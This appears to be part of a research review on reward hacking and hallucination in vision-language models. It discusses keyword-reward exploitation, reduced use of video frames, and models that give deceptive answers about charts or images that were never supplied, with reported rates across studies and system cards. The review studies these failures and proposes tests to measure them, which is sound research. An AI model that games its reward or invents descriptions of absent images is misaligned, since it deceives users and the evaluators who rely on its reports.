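Rewarding keywords for visual evidence made the hacking worse at every model size. A model can earn this reward by writing "kettle" in the right place, whether or not it has found a kettle in the image. On questions about charts, a judge that checked the meaning of the stated evidence instead of its keywords lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. This is weak support for checking meaning, because the task changed as well as the checking method. The same model judged the evidence during training and graded the results.

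Yao and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning creates new failures as well as preserving old ones. Part of their evidence is that hacking was more common among responses that earned more reward than the earlier model's responses to the same requests. But those earlier responses may also have been unacceptable, so direct comparisons are more convincing. With the form-only reward, the 2B model's responses scored 0.98 points lower than before on a ten-point scale, and 54.9% of the 32B model's responses got worse.

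Another test used an extreme reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. GRPO models exploited this reward in 48% to 53% of responses, compared with 67% to 68% for RLOO, a related algorithm. GRPO may do better here because it divides by the spread of the rewards, which makes +5 and −1 equivalent to 1 and 0.

None of these results shows whether a model uses the image poorly or misreports what it recognizes. A model that refuses everything or cites evidence it doesn't have may still recognize what is in the picture. Telling these apart would require tests with blank or altered images.

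### Videos with shuffled frames

The reward for correct answers can also make a model less sensitive to what happens in a video. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about videos and regularly tested it on separate multiple-choice questions, with the frames both in order and shuffled. Early in training, 75% to 78% of its answers stayed the same after shuffling. Between about steps 16 and 24, the share rose to 91%. A second run with a different random seed behaved almost identically.

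Xu then added a penalty for correct answers that stayed the same:

reward = 0.9a + 0.1f − λh.

Here a is 1 for a correct answer, f is 1 for the right format, and h is 1 if the answer is correct and shuffling doesn't change it. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

| Penalty strength λ | Answers unchanged by shuffling, late in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% |
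| 2 | 48% | 55% |

A stronger penalty therefore reduced the effect. At λ = 1, the share of unchanged answers rose to 89% and then fell to 67%, so the change was reversible in that run. When Xu added this penalty for 50 steps before the jump, the share ended at 60%, but when the penalty came well after the jump, the share stayed between 78% and 88%.

Xu interprets unchanged answers after the frames are shuffled as a sign that the model has stopped using the video, but shuffling leaves every frame intact. A model that uses the video well should give the same answer about a car's color whether or not the frames are shuffled. Some of the rise in unchanged answers could come from better use of single frames.

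Xu suggests that accuracy dropped because the penalty removed correct answers that the model had reached without using the video. But at λ = 1, a correct, well-formatted answer earns 0 if it stays the same when the frames are shuffled, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The penalty may therefore also have taught the model to give wrong answers to some questions it could answer correctly, or to detect shuffled frames and change its answer. Testing the model with blank videos would be a better way to tell whether it was using the video than measuring the drop in accuracy.

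### Images that were never supplied

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes an extreme test in which models were asked questions about charts with all the charts removed. The older model o3 gave deceptive responses 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks it couldn't complete, including questions with a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting this. The two models differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a reward can teach a model to notice that an image is missing.

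The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives rates for two versions of the test.

| Model | Strict output format | Lenient output format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes part of the rise to instructions such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to say that the chart is missing. GPT-5.2 followed the format rather than report the missing chart. But the rate also rose with lenient instructions, so the format can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates deception by that later model in conversations representative of ordinary use, so its estimates aren't comparable with the missing-chart figures.

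Academic studies have found that models from several companies often describe images they were not given. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models questions about images in 20 categories without providing the images. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions typical of benchmarks, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. They invented details such as specific license plates and expiration dates. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that didn't exist, it reported diseases more often than normal findings.

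In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models that received no relevant visual evidence. They cut the rate to 7.5% with a separate program that checks whether the image matches the question and withholds the answer if it doesn't.

A model can fail in this way and still use the pictures it does receive. Some models in *Same Reward, Different Skills* depend completely on the plot when there is one but give a default answer when there isn't. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests a simpler cause, that ordinary training data contains no missing or mismatched images, so models don't learn how to respond to them. The paper's method, which trains a model to distinguish the right image for a question from wrong ones, eliminated invented answers about blank images. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images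 of the right kind, such as a different scan. The model also declined to answer questions about some valid images.

If every prompt in reward training comes with a picture, the model is never rewarded for writing "There is no image here". A blind person whose photograph failed to upload could then receive a confident description of a kitchen. Developers could include some blank images and reward the model for saying they are blank, but they would have to check that it doesn't start refusing to describe dark or blurred photographs.

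### When description training helps with other visual tasks

In two studies, models became slightly better at answering questions about images after reward training on descriptions. They should have become worse if this training generally weakened their use of images. *ClaimDiff-RL* applied its actor-only reward to the public Qwen3-VL-32B without first training it to imitate captions. The model's average score on five question-answering tests rose from 66.90 to 67.52. Four scores rose by 0.4 to 1.2 points, and the fifth, on high-resolution images, stayed at 74.5.

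A gain of 0.6 points from a single run could be due to chance, but it is evidence against a large general loss. Imitating captions did far more harm, lowering the score on high-resolution images from 74.5 to 53.5. Later training with the relative reward raised it only to 66.5. The image encoder was frozen in both stages, so it can't have caused these changes.

Lu and colleagues evaluated VCap with the Prism method, in which another model answers questions using only the descriptions. The average score across four tests went from 64.65 to 64.70 after the first round of training and to 66.58 after the second. In the first round, scores on three of the tests rose by 0.9 points on average, but a drop on the fourth, V*, canceled most of those gains. All the V* scores are multiples of 1/191, so the test apparently has 191 questions, and the drop amounts to five of them.

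These gains don't show that VCap itself would answer visual questions better, since it may only have started to mention details it already recognized.

The separate VCap model for video gives more direct evidence, because it answered questions about videos without training on such questions. Its scores rose by 3.4, 2.3 and 0.7 points on three tests and fell by 0.3 on a fourth. (The four printed scores average 59.4 before training and 61.0 after it, a smaller gain than the 2.8 points that the paper reports.)

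Even these gains may not come from better use of the video. Asadi and colleagues tested four frontier models on six image and video benchmarks without the visual input, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. One of the six was VideoMMMU, the test on which VCap gained most. Showing that description training improved VCap's use of the video would also require testing both versions without the video. If the gain remained, it would have little to do with better use of the video.

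### From answers to descriptions

Most of this evidence concerns answers, and only some of the models had trained on descriptions.

| Study | What the reward training covered | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ye, Jiang and colleagues | Answers about diagrams and plots | Answers |
| Yao and colleagues | Answers and refusals | Answers and refusals, with their stated evidence |
| Xu | Answers about videos | Multiple-choice answers |
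| OpenAI | Many kinds of task | Answers about missing charts |
| Asadi and colleagues | No controlled training | Answers and descriptions without images |
| *ClaimDiff-RL* | Descriptions | Answers from images |
| Lu and colleagues, images | Descriptions | Another model's answers from the descriptions |
| Lu and colleagues, video | Descriptions | Answers from videos |

How accurately a model answers questions about images is some evidence of how accurately it describes them, because the same language model produces both answers and descriptions from the same visual tokens. A model that can no longer find a named point on a plot will probably describe plots less accurately too. The size of the drop is hard to predict, because the model can leave the point out of a description but has to give an answer when asked about it.

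It is risky to infer from better average answers that descriptions remain well grounded. In the 400-step runs, accuracy on geometry more than doubled while grounding declined, and an average over five tests could rise despite a similar decline. The results with grey images don't apply directly to descriptions, because a request for a description contains little information about the picture.

A better test would use pairs of photographs that differ in one fact, such as a kitchen with red cups and an edited copy with blue ones. The describer would write about both photographs before and after reward training, and researchers would count the pairs in which it gets both colors right. If it leaves out the color more often after training, its descriptions have become less complete. If it more often writes "red" for both, researchers could ask it directly about the color to see whether it can still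 tell the two apart. As a control, researchers could train a second copy of the describer on grey canvases while the judge scores its descriptions against the real photographs. This copy would have no pictures to learn from, so any improvement it shows on real photographs must come from learning what to mention and how to phrase it.
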